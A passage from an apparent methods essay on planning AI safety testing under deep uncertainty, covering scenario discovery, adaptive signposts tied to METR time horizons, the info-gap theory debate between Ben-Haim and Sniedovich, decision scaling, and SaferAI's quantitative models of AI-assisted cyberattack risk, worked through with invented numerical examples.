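They conclude that PRIM still appears to be the algorithm of choice, but this rests heavily on interpretability. On the rectangle, the diagonal tree did slightly better than PRIM on both measures other than interpretability. HHCART(D) described the barbell as a single region, but it needed four inequalities that each combined both factors, and rules like these are hard to explain to anyone who has to act on them.

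Some diagonal rules are easy to understand, though. No single box can match the even plan's failures, because their edge runs diagonally across the square. The rule "a plus b is more than 120" matches them exactly, and a tester can read it as a limit on total harm. A rule that added harm to the speed at which criminals take up a model would be much harder to interpret.

### From a failure region to a few test scenarios

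A box can contain dozens of failing futures, and a team has time to build tests around perhaps three or four. If the team picks the worst ones, they may all be nearly the same. Picking the most varied futures avoids this but may waste tests on futures in which the plan works.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, put the two ideas together. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a version with two steps. They first discard every future that isn't bad enough to matter. From the rest, they choose the set with the highest diversity score:

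diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance between any two futures in the set + w × average distance

The distances measure how much the futures' results differ on a common scale. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. Without the first term, a set could score well even if two of its futures were nearly identical, as long as the others were far away.

Suppose the even plan fails in these five futures and the team can afford three tests:

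| Failing future | a | b | Harm left by the even plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 30 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 95 | 31.25 |
| 4 | 62 | 62 | 31 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 42.5 |

If the team chose by severity, it would take futures 2 and 5, which are almost the same, and then either 1 or 3. If it measures distance directly by a and b and sets w to 0.5, the set of 1, 2 and 5 has a diversity of about 24. The set of 1, 2 and 3 has the highest score, about 65, and covers a severe cyberattack threat, a severe agent threat, and both at once.

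This procedure can also select failures outside PRIM's box. If an analyst chose four futures from all 89 biofuel cases, not just the 68 in the box, sets that included cases from outside the box would tend to score higher because those cases are unlike the others. A computer can check all of the about 2.4 million possible sets of four.

Eker and Kwakkel warn against choosing scenarios from the weaknesses of just one plan, because another plan may fail under different conditions. For example, the 6-and-2 plan fails when a is 20 and b is 80, but the even plan doesn't. A team comparing the two should pool the failures of both plans before choosing scenarios. When Eker and Kwakkel used their selected scenarios to search for new plans for the lake pollution problem, they found more robust plans than they found using a single reference scenario.

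A chosen future, such as one with a at 95 and b at 30, gives only the amount of harm from each threat. Before anyone can test it as a threat scenario, someone has to describe how criminals would use the AI model to cause that much harm and which of its abilities they would need. If the model of the threats has more detailed factors, such as how quickly criminals adopt the AI model or which safeguards fail, the box will supply more of that description.

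### Whether the scenarios help people decide

At a seminar covered by Maven's Notebook (2023), the researcher Andrew Parker quoted the claim that scenarios can change decision makers' assumptions about how the world works. There is little evidence for such claims. Phadnis (2017) describes an extensive search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students as subjects. Two of them measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

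*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with experts and two experiments on the output of scenario discovery, which are among the few experiments on the newer methods. The experiments compared ordinary boxes with boxes on rotated axes, which combine factors as the "a plus b" rule does. People preferred the rotated boxes because they were more accurate and simpler, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. That fits the contrast between a rule about total harm, which combines similar factors, and one that adds harm to speed.

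In the interviews, the experts found traditional written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. A testing team might do well to use written threat scenarios when drawing up its list and scenario discovery when deciding how to divide its time among them. Still, experts' opinions of a tool are weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

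In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of options. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often.

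This is the most direct evidence that the format can change what people choose, and the change is in the direction RDM's developers would hope for. However, Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst futures. If scenarios work this way, a team that uses them may drift towards worst-case planning without meaning to. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a fishery in which guarding against the worst future is a mistake, to see whether the scenario group still does better.

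Columbia Climate School's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes the original plan for the research, in which the tool would initially hide the best strategy and the researchers would measure how often participants discovered it. That strategy was adaptive and met conflicting goals even though scientists disagreed about how many fish could safely be caught. The published result is about choosing among options, and the similar exploration in the two groups gives no sign that scenarios made people more inventive. Revising a plan requires that kind of invention. Steinmann (2024) also notes that researchers have done little to evaluate the scenarios that these methods generate.

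### Revising the plan

Once a team knows the conditions under which its plan fails, it can try to repair the plan. The analyst then runs the repaired plan through the same futures, because a repair can cause failures under other conditions.

In the two-threat example, the even plan's failures need two different repairs. When one threat is much worse than the other, the team can move effort between them. With a at 100 and b at 30, the 6-and-2 plan leaves 27.5 units of harm and passes. But when both weights are above 60, no split of the 8 units meets the standard. Every split leaves harm of at least half the square root of a × b, which is more than 30 whenever a × b exceeds 3,600.

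About 85 per cent of the even plan's failures are of this second kind. Even a team that knew both weights exactly and always chose the best split could reduce the share of failing futures only from 32 to about 27 per cent. Most of the failures therefore come from the size of the budget, which a team could miss if it compared only ways of dividing 8 units.

With 12 units of testing, 6 for each threat, the plan would never fail, because it would leave at most 25 units of harm. But that is 50 per cent more testing than the even plan's 8 units, and in 68 per cent of futures the team doesn't need the extra 4. An adaptive plan adds them only if there are signs that they are necessary. The team starts with the even plan and agrees on a signpost, such as early test results suggesting that a and b add up to more than 120. It also prepares a response, perhaps by getting the company to agree in advance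 to delay the release and by keeping extra testers available.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is one formal method for building longer plans of this type. Planners map out sequences of actions in advance and switch from one action to the next at a tipping point, when the current action no longer meets their goals. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* notes that scenario discovery can help identify these tipping points.

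An adaptive plan depends on accurate signposts. If the early tests underestimate the total harm by a fifth, the signpost appears only when a and b actually add up to more than 150. The plan then fails in 19.5 per cent of futures, which is better than 32 per cent but far from zero. The team could avoid this by acting at a reading of 96 instead of 120. But if the tests are accurate, the team will then spend the extra 4 units in 54 per cent of futures, although it needs them in only 32 per cent.

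### Signposts that go out of date

A signpost for AI can also become obsolete because the systems improve so quickly. One candidate signpost is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The tasks mostly involve software, so the measure is more directly relevant to what agents can do than to, say, help with pathogens. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it about tenfold in a year.

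Suppose a team thinks that agents would become seriously dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, and that its response takes six months to prepare. If it expects the horizon to double every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, it will place the signpost at 55 hours. But at the current pace, the horizon goes from 55 to 100 hours in about three months, so the response would be ready three months late. To get six months' warning, the team would have to place the signpost at about 31 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours.

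Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough (95 per cent interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The 27 hours reported in November came from new, harder tasks, so it isn't a clean test of the forecast. A team that had tied its signpost to the old tasks would have had to reset it.

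The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace of growth, a signpost set at a fixed number of hours could therefore come over four months too early or too late.

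Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for current models, because the irregularity lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes and their horizons are far longer.

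A team that uses such a signpost should probably give it an expiry date. On METR's trend, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports. If the team checks the signpost only when a new report is due, most of the warning time could already have passed.

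## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

Robust decision making requires the analyst to give every uncertain factor a range, and in the two-threat example, lowering the top of one range reversed the ranking of the plans. Info-gap theory does not require ranges. The analyst starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan fails to meet its standard.

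An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. Yakov Ben-Haim, who teaches mechanical engineering at the Technion, set out info-gap theory in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001; second edition 2006) and wrote the chapter on it in the open-access book *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Springer, 2019).

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) expects even good models to be wrong about people, because people act on what they learn and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow. A model based on past behaviour therefore can't fully predict what they will do. For example, criminals with a new AI system will probably find uses for it that neither they nor the testers have thought of yet. Ben-Haim still wants analysts to use their models, because the alternative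 is never to act, but he wants them to look for a decision with acceptable results even if the model is badly wrong.

### Estimate, error and limit

Suppose the testing team estimates the harm weight for cyberattacks, a, at 60 and the weight for agents that exceed their instructions, b, at 20. It has records of cyberattacks but little experience with such agents, so it trusts the first estimate more. It decides that the error in b, as a proportion of the estimate, could grow three times as fast as the error in a. (These numbers are invented too.)

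Ben-Haim calls the size of the error the horizon of uncertainty, h. At h = 0.1, a can be 10 per cent above or below its estimate, and b can be 30 per cent above or below. Both come to 6 units, so in absolute terms the two weights can move equally far, by 60h. Each value of h gives the team a set of possible futures:

U(h) = {(a, b) : |a − 60| ≤ 60h, |b − 20| ≤ 60h, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0}

At h = 0, the set contains only the estimate. As h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones, like nested boxes around the point (60, 20). Ben-Haim's lecture slides from the Technion (2025) list these two properties and add that there is "no known worst case", because h usually has no upper limit. The team can therefore drop the ceiling of 100 on each weight and keep only the limits that follow from what a factor means, such as that harm can't be negative.

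The uncertain factors can be probabilities. In an example from the slides, an engineer estimates the probability that each of two components will fail and the probability that both will. The sets grow around those three estimates but leave out impossible combinations, such as a joint failure probability higher than the failure probability of one of the components. A tester could use the same set-up for two safeguards that criminals have to get past.

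The team then sets a limit, L, on the harm that remains after release. A plan's robustness is the largest h at which it stays within the limit in every future in the set. If H(d, u) is the harm that plan d leaves in future u, then:

robustness(d, L) = max { h ≥ 0 : H(d, u) ≤ L for every u in U(h) }

For both plans, the worst future in any set is the one in which both weights are as high as they can be, at 60 + 60h and 20 + 60h. The even plan lets through a quarter of each threat, while the 6-and-2 plan lets through an eighth of the first and half of the second:

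- even plan: (60 + 60h)/4 + (20 + 60h)/4 = 20 + 30h
- 6-and-2 plan: (60 + 60h)/8 + (20 + 60h)/2 = 17.5 + 37.5h

Setting each of these equal to L and solving for h gives the plan's robustness, which is (L − 20)/30 for the even plan and (L − 17.5)/37.5 for the 6-and-2 plan.

| Limit on remaining harm | Even plan tolerates | 6-and-2 plan tolerates | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 6-and-2 |
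| 25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 6-and-2 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Even |

For example, at a limit of 25, the 6-and-2 plan is certain to pass if a is at most 20 per cent above its estimate and b is at most 60 per cent above its estimate.

### Why the preference reverses

If the estimates are right, the 6-and-2 plan leaves less harm than the even plan, 17.5 units against 20. But it puts little effort into the threat that the team knows less about, so half of any underestimate of b is added to the harm. Each 0.1 of h adds 3.75 units of harm under this plan and only 3 under the even plan. Under a strict limit, neither plan can tolerate much error, and the 6-and-2 plan does better because its harm starts lower. The even plan does better under a loose limit because its harm grows more slowly. Both plans leave 30 units of harm at h = 1/3, where a is 80 and b is 40.

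Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal and considers it a very general property of decisions under uncertainty. The main example is the "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology looks better than the old one but people know much less about how it could go wrong. Users should keep the old technology if it reliably does what they need, and switch if it clearly doesn't. Ben-Haim therefore rejects both "always try to improve" and "leave well alone" as general rules, because the right choice depends on what the users need.

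People who choose the plan with the best predicted result never face this question. But a plan that must do as well as predicted has no margin for error. The team's estimates predict 17.5 units of harm for the 6-and-2 plan, so the team has to accept more than that to gain any margin.

So two testers who agree on the estimates and on how the errors grow can still prefer different plans, because one sets the limit at 40 units of harm and the other at 25. Discussing the limit would help them more than discussing the threats. At the limit of 30 that the team has used so far, the plans tie, so the team could choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

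The team can also check whether to skip the second threat. Spending all 8 units on cyberattacks would leave 23.75 units of harm if the estimates are right. That is within a limit of 25, but the plan tolerates an error of only 0.02 at that limit, and 0.25 at a limit of 40. Ben-Haim (2010) treats the choice of how much error a plan should tolerate as a value judgement that the mathematics can inform but not replace.

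Errors can also be favourable. The opportuneness function gives the smallest error at which a plan could do much better than expected, leaving no more than some very low level of harm, W:

opportuneness(d, W) = min { h ≥ 0 : H(d, u) ≤ W for at least one u in U(h) }

A low value is good here because it means a little luck would be enough. For harm to fall to 10 units, the even plan needs an h of 0.33 and the 6-and-2 plan only 0.20. The 6-and-2 plan is therefore better placed to benefit from luck, although the even plan is safer at a limit of 40. Ben-Haim expects designers to look mainly at robustness because they are usually, and rightly, averse to risk. A team that tests for catastrophes has even more reason to focus on robustness.

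### What lies beyond the first failure

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". The central objection is that the analysis is local, covering only the neighbourhood of the estimate.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that a plan's robustness stays the same however far the possibilities extend beyond the first failure. At a limit of 25, the 6-and-2 plan tolerates an error of 0.20 whether b could reach 50 or 5,000. The analyst widens the set of possibilities only until the plan fails somewhere, so they don't learn how it would do beyond that point.

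A plan can therefore rank first near the estimate and still fail in most futures. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) illustrates this with a graph of two invented decisions. The same happens with the testing plans. At a limit of 25, the 6-and-2 plan is more robust than the even plan, but if both weights range from 0 to 100, the 6-and-2 plan fails in 62.5 per cent of futures and the even plan in 50 per cent.

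Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis isn't local because its model is a family of sets, usually without an outer boundary. This doesn't answer the theorem, since the calculation never uses the sets beyond the first failure. Ben-Haim's better reply is that the analyst finds out how wrong the estimate can be without assuming that it is right. The 6-and-2 plan stays within 25 units as long as a is at most 72 and b at most 32, which even people who distrust the estimate can accept. But the team can't conclude that the 6-and-2 plan is safer than the even plan without some reason to think the true values are near the estimate.

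Sniedovich wants analysts to examine the entire space of possibilities, or at least a large representative sample. The results would again depend on the ranges chosen. If b can't exceed 40, the 6-and-2 plan fails in about 11 per cent of futures and the even plan in 20 per cent, so their ranking reverses. Sniedovich is right that info-gap theory leaves most of the space unexamined, but a global analysis requires a boundary, which the team may be no better able to defend than an estimate.

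### Sensitivity to the estimate

A poor estimate may lead to a poor recommendation. Sniedovich shows this with an investor who divides a sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. When the estimated returns are 16 and 14, info-gap theory recommends putting 60 per cent into the first asset. As the estimates move along a line from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the share recommended for the first asset rises from nothing to everything. Sniedovich asks why an investor who can't tell which estimate is right should follow advice based on any one of them.

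The testing team has the same problem. In the table below, only the estimates change, and the errors still grow by 60h units for each weight.

| Estimates of a and b | Limit 25: even, 6-and-2 | Limit 40: even, 6-and-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | 0.17, **0.20** | **0.67**, 0.60 |
| 60 and 30 | **0.08**, 0.07 | **0.58**, 0.47 |
| 80 and 10 | 0.08, **0.27** | 0.58, **0.67** |

The preference reversal disappears in the second and third rows. With the strict limit, the choice of plan changes once the estimate of b rises from 20 to about 27. The 6-and-2 plan tolerates a larger error of 12 units in b, because it passes if b turns out to be 32 and a is no more than 72. The ranking of the plans is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates than the performance of either plan is, and a team that sees only the robustness figures could easily miss this.

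In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists use the method and raised four concerns: the analysis is local, it is sensitive to the first estimate, users choose arbitrarily how the errors grow, and users bring in ideas of plausibility that the theory officially excludes.

The objection about how errors grow seems at least as serious for testers as Sniedovich's. The preference reversal depends on assuming that the proportional error in b grows three times as fast as the error in a. If the two grew at the same rate, worst-case harm would be 20 + 20h for the even plan and 17.5 + 17.5h for the 6-and-2 plan, so the 6-and-2 plan would be more robust at every limit. At a limit of 40, the even plan is more robust only if the error in b grows more than about 2.1 times as fast. The team chose a factor of three because it knew less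 about agents, but that would justify a factor of two equally well.

A team can address both problems by repeating the analysis with several estimates, as Sniedovich recommends, and with several rates of error. If the same plan comes out best every time, the team can be more confident in it. If not, the team knows which estimate to work on. Hayes and colleagues ask future users to explain why the method should help in their case, instead of just declaring that it handles severe uncertainty. These repeated runs would be a reasonable start.

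### Whether it is a form of Wald's rule

The dispute is also about whether info-gap theory is new. Ben-Haim presented it as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich proves that it is a case of Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

The proof turns the choice of a plan into a game. The team names a plan and a value of h, and an opponent then picks the worst future in U(h) for that plan. If the plan still meets the limit, the team scores h. Otherwise it scores zero. Suppose the limit is 25 units of harm and the team names the 6-and-2 plan. With h at 0.20, the worst future leaves exactly 25 units, so the team scores 0.20. With h at 0.21, the worst future leaves about 25.4 units, so the team scores zero. Under Wald's rule, the team chooses the plan and value of h with the highest worst-case score, and this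 is always the same plan that info-gap theory selects.

Sniedovich's *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) adds that a plan's robustness is the same as its "radius of stability". Engineers and mathematicians have used this measure since the 1960s to find how far they can disturb a system from its normal state before it becomes unstable. They usually apply it to small disturbances around a state they know well, and someone facing deep uncertainty doesn't have that knowledge.

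In the 2006 edition, Ben-Haim insisted that maximising robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis", partly on the grounds that sets which grow without limit contain no worst case. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) answers that an unbounded set can have a worst case. The sine function, for example, has a lowest value over the whole number line. The point is mathematically correct but doesn't apply to the testing plans, whose harm keeps rising as a and b rise. Without a ceiling on the weights, both plans have unlimited worst-case harm, so Wald's rule can't choose between them if the team applies it directly to harm.

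Ben-Haim also argues that the two methods can recommend different plans. Suppose the team believes that its error is no larger than h = 0.5. The even plan then leaves at most 35 units of harm and the 6-and-2 plan at most 36.25, so a team that minimises the worst harm picks the even plan. If the limit is 25, neither plan can guarantee success, and a team using info-gap theory picks the 6-and-2 plan because it keeps harm within the limit over a larger range of errors. Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always describe an info-gap user as following Wald's rule by assuming that the user believes in a suitable horizon. But a real decision maker can't adopt a belief about the horizon just because it makes the worst case acceptable.

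Sniedovich has shown that info-gap theory has the mathematical form of Wald's rule, which refutes the claim that it is radically new. But Ben-Haim has shown that using it is different from choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case harm, and this matters more to a testing team. Info-gap theory requires the team to decide how much harm it can accept, whereas ranking plans by their worst imaginable outcome requires it to decide how bad things could get and leaves most plans tied.

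### Whether more robust plans are likelier to succeed

Info-gap theory assigns no probabilities to the futures in its sets, not even equal ones, so the more robust of two plans isn't necessarily more likely to work, though most people will assume that it is. Ben-Haim wrote in 1994, about an early version of the theory, that the size of the tolerated error "has no connotation of likelihood". Leaving out probabilities has one advantage over counting futures, since dividing a future into several similar versions doesn't change a plan's robustness.

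Users often reintroduce likelihood anyway, which is what Hayes and colleagues mean by plausibility. Sniedovich's review quotes ecologists who recommend the method for finding the decisions most likely to succeed. It also quotes a 2009 report for the British government that calls it paradoxical to assume, under supposedly severe uncertainty, that futures become less likely the further they are from an estimate.

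Ben-Haim's answer is a group of "proxy theorems". They show that under certain conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also raises its probability of success or leaves it unchanged. That probability is still unknown, and Ben-Haim adds that it might be very small.

At a limit of 40, the even plan is more robust than the 6-and-2 plan, but it can still fail where the 6-and-2 plan passes. If a is 150 and b is 20, the even plan leaves 42.5 units and fails, while the 6-and-2 plan leaves 28.75 and passes. If a is 60 and b is 80, the even plan passes and the 6-and-2 plan fails. Which plan is more likely to succeed depends on which kind of future is more likely, and the robustness figures don't measure that.

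Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets follow info-gap strategies, and argues that competition would have eliminated these strategies if they worked poorly. But an animal forages every day and soon goes hungry if it chooses badly. Testers get no such feedback on the threats that worry them most, so this evidence doesn't transfer well to their decisions.

A team could admit that it thinks the truth is more likely to be near its estimate than far away. This is a weak judgement about probability, so the team could no longer claim that the method needs no such judgements. But it is easier to defend than a precise probability, and some judgement of this kind seems necessary if robustness is to guide the choice of plan.

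### Threats with and without an estimate

Info-gap theory suits hospital ransomware fairly well. A team can use past attacks to estimate the harm but doesn't know how much AI will change future ones, and it can say how much worse the attacks would have to become before its plan fails. Sniedovich concludes that the theory can't both assume severe uncertainty and search around an estimate, because a good estimate means the uncertainty isn't severe and a bad one gives no reason to search around it. This leaves out estimates like the ransomware one, which are informative but have an error of unknown size.

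Info-gap analysis can also help the team justify leaving a threat out. Suppose the even plan has a limit of 40 and the team is considering ignoring a third threat with an estimated harm of 2. If the other estimates are right, the plan leaves 20 units of harm, so the third threat could be ten times as harmful as estimated before the total exceeds the limit. A colleague who wants to test that threat would have to argue that it is more than ten times as harmful as estimated, or that the other estimates are also too low.

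The method doesn't suit a threat that nobody has estimated, because the sets then have no centre. The team could enter zero as the estimate, but the result would depend entirely on how fast it let the error grow. At a limit of 40, the even plan's robustness is 0.67 without the new threat, 0.33 if the harm from the new threat grows by 30h, and 0.10 if it grows by 170h. The robustness figure would be a guess, because nobody could say which rate is right.

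The method also fails when experts' estimates differ as widely as they do for the engineered pandemic. The expert who puts the pandemic's probability at 1 in 10,000 would test it before the ransomware, which is the right order on expected harm unless the estimate is more than five times too high. The expert who puts it at 1 in a million would test the ransomware first, which is right unless the estimate is more than 20 times too low. Both choices look fairly robust, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100, so each lies well outside the other's margin. Both margins end at 1 in 50,000, the threshold the team found without deciding which expert to believe.

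## Decision scaling: finding the failure point before asking how likely it is

The team could find the 1-in-50,000 threshold just by dividing 200 deaths by 10 million. Decision scaling is a procedure for finding such thresholds in more complicated problems.

Water engineers developed the method because climate forecasts often made their decisions harder. The usual approach starts with projections from global climate models, converts them into local temperature and rainfall, and feeds those into models of rivers and reservoirs. Engineers may then find that they need to do nothing under one projection and build something very expensive under another. *Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) reverses the order. It asks whether the climate that favours one action is more or less likely than the climate that favours another, rather than what the future climate will be.

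The method has three steps. The analyst begins by asking the people who run and depend on the system which conditions have caused trouble before and how bad performance would have to be to require action. The analyst also builds a model that calculates the system's performance from climate conditions.

Next, the analyst varies the climate across every condition that is even remotely plausible, ignoring for now how likely each one is. This produces a map of how the system responds, which the analyst divides into regions by which decision is best in each.

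Forecasts come in only at the last step, when the analyst estimates a probability for each region. For a decision d, the expected loss is:

expected loss(d) = L(d, region 1) × P(region 1) + L(d, region 2) × P(region 2) + …

L is the decision's loss in a region, and P is the region's probability. If the standard is pass or fail, L is 1 where the system misses it and 0 where the system meets it. The expected loss is then the total probability of the regions where the decision fails.

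### Boston's reservoirs

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified model of the reservoirs that supply Boston. They assumed a demand of 300 million gallons a day, well above the city's actual use, so their results are not a forecast for Boston. The reservoirs had to meet demand 95 per cent of the time, which they chose as a typical planning target, though in a real study they would have asked the users to set the standard.

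They generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows and cut them into 50-year segments. The average inflow in a segment explained 98 per cent of the variation in reliability, so a simple formula based on average temperature and rainfall could replace the full simulation. Reliability hardly changes over a large area of the resulting map, but it drops quickly where temperature rises a lot and rainfall rises only a little, because more water evaporates and less reaches the reservoirs.

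Brown and colleagues then placed 39 climate projections on the map and counted how many fell in the failing region. The count gave a probability of failure below 15 per cent in each of four periods between 2000 and 2100, which supported taking no action for the time being.

Reliability came close to the threshold or fell below it in projections with moderately high warming and little extra rain. The hottest projections did not fail, so a planner who had tested only the most extreme climates could have missed the problem. Testers could make the same mistake by assuming the most dramatic threat scenario is the one most likely to defeat their plan.

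The 15 per cent figure is much less certain than the map. It treats all 39 projections as equally likely, and they aren't independent, because climate models share many assumptions. Brown and colleagues call such probabilities subjective, because nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against what happens. They suggest using them as weights on the risks, or in some cases as a "tie breaker". They also tell planners to keep watching for the climate in the one projection where reliability fell far below the standard, because it is still possible even if it is unlikely.

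The example is small, but *Linking climate projections to performance* (2014) applied the method to a large and complex Australian water system.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the testing team believes only two worlds are possible. In the first, criminals are the main problem, so a is 80 and b is 20. In the second, agents that exceed their instructions are the main problem, so a is 20 and b is 80.

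| Plan | Harm left in the first world | Harm left in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 6-and-2 | 20 | 42.5 |
| Even | 25 | 25 |

If the second world has probability p, the 6-and-2 plan's expected harm is 20(1 − p) + 42.5p, or 20 + 22.5p. The even plan's expected harm is 25 for any p, so the even plan is better when p is above 5/22.5, or about 22 per cent. Experts therefore need to agree only on whether p is above or below that threshold. One who says 30 per cent and one who says 70 per cent can both choose the even plan.

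Asking which world is more likely, as Brown and colleagues do with climates, would sometimes give the wrong answer here. If the second world has a 40 per cent probability, it is still the less likely one, but the 6-and-2 plan's expected harm is already 29. The break-even probability is well below half because the 6-and-2 plan prevents only 5 units of harm in the first world and adds 17.5 in the second.

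A pass-or-fail standard would give yet another answer. With a harm limit of 30, the even plan passes in both worlds and the 6-and-2 plan fails in the second, so the even plan is safer however unlikely the second world is. The team has to decide whether the even plan's 5 extra units of harm in the first world matter. If they don't, the team doesn't need the 22 per cent figure.

The team doesn't need to assume two worlds. In any future, the 6-and-2 plan leaves less harm than the even plan if b is less than half of a. Because harm under both plans rises in proportion to a and b, the even plan has the lower expected harm whenever the average of b is more than half the average of a. Disagreements about anything else in the experts' forecasts don't affect the choice.

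They do have to agree on how well testing works. The 22 per cent depends on the guess that every 2 units of testing halve the harm from a threat, and a different guess moves it a long way:

| Share of harm that every 2 units remove | Even plan is better above |
|---|---|
| One third | 33% |
| Half | 22% |
| Two thirds | 8% |

When testing works well, the first few units of testing remove most of the harm from a threat, so the team gains more by spreading its effort across threats. An expert who gives the second world a 15 per cent probability should choose the even plan only if testing is very effective. The team might therefore learn more from its own record of finding and fixing problems than from another forecast of the threats.

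### The case for estimating likelihood throughout

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wants the analysis to include estimates of likelihood from the start. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". Someone choosing between precautions has to compare what each would achieve with what it would cost. Analysts can also use the numbers to find the step in an attack where AI helps most, and the estimate that adds most to the uncertainty in the overall result.

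This is a good objection to stopping at scenario discovery. The team can learn from a box that its even plan fails when both threats are severe, but not whether that danger justifies 4 more units of testing.

Touzet and colleagues recommend several tools that other industries already use, including event trees, which start with one event and branch at each later step. In one of their examples, a company releases an AI model that is good at phishing, without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. If the probabilities along one path were 50, 40 and 5 per cent (invented figures), the whole path would have a probability of 1 per cent.

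A Bayesian network is a diagram of which factors affect which others, with a probability for each factor given the ones that influence it. The links matter because failures often occur together. Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. But suppose one AI model in ten is capable enough to beat each safeguard 82 per cent of the time, and the rest beat each one 2 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but both fail 6.8 per cent of the time.

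Where data are missing, the numbers come from structured elicitation, a formal procedure for questioning experts. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks used one version of this procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish the limits of such methods for the most advanced AI.

### A quantified model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has also tried this out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model uses the same basic formula:

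expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. This links a system's test scores to an amount of damage, which ordinary capability tests don't do.

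Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This took too long to repeat for every scenario, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts for the other eight.

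Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems of October 2025, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still if attackers had a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks, and this second estimate is probably the better guide to current systems.

Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would mostly hinder these attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages further. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method rather than the threat.

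Murray and colleagues compared real and simulated experts on the only scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the real experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The formula multiplies its factors, so errors compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 54 per cent too low, the total would be about a tenth of the correct figure.

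Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words like "low" and "severe". But a tenfold error could easily reverse the order of two threats, so the model can't yet support many of the trade-offs that Touzet and colleagues have in mind.

### How much late probabilities can settle

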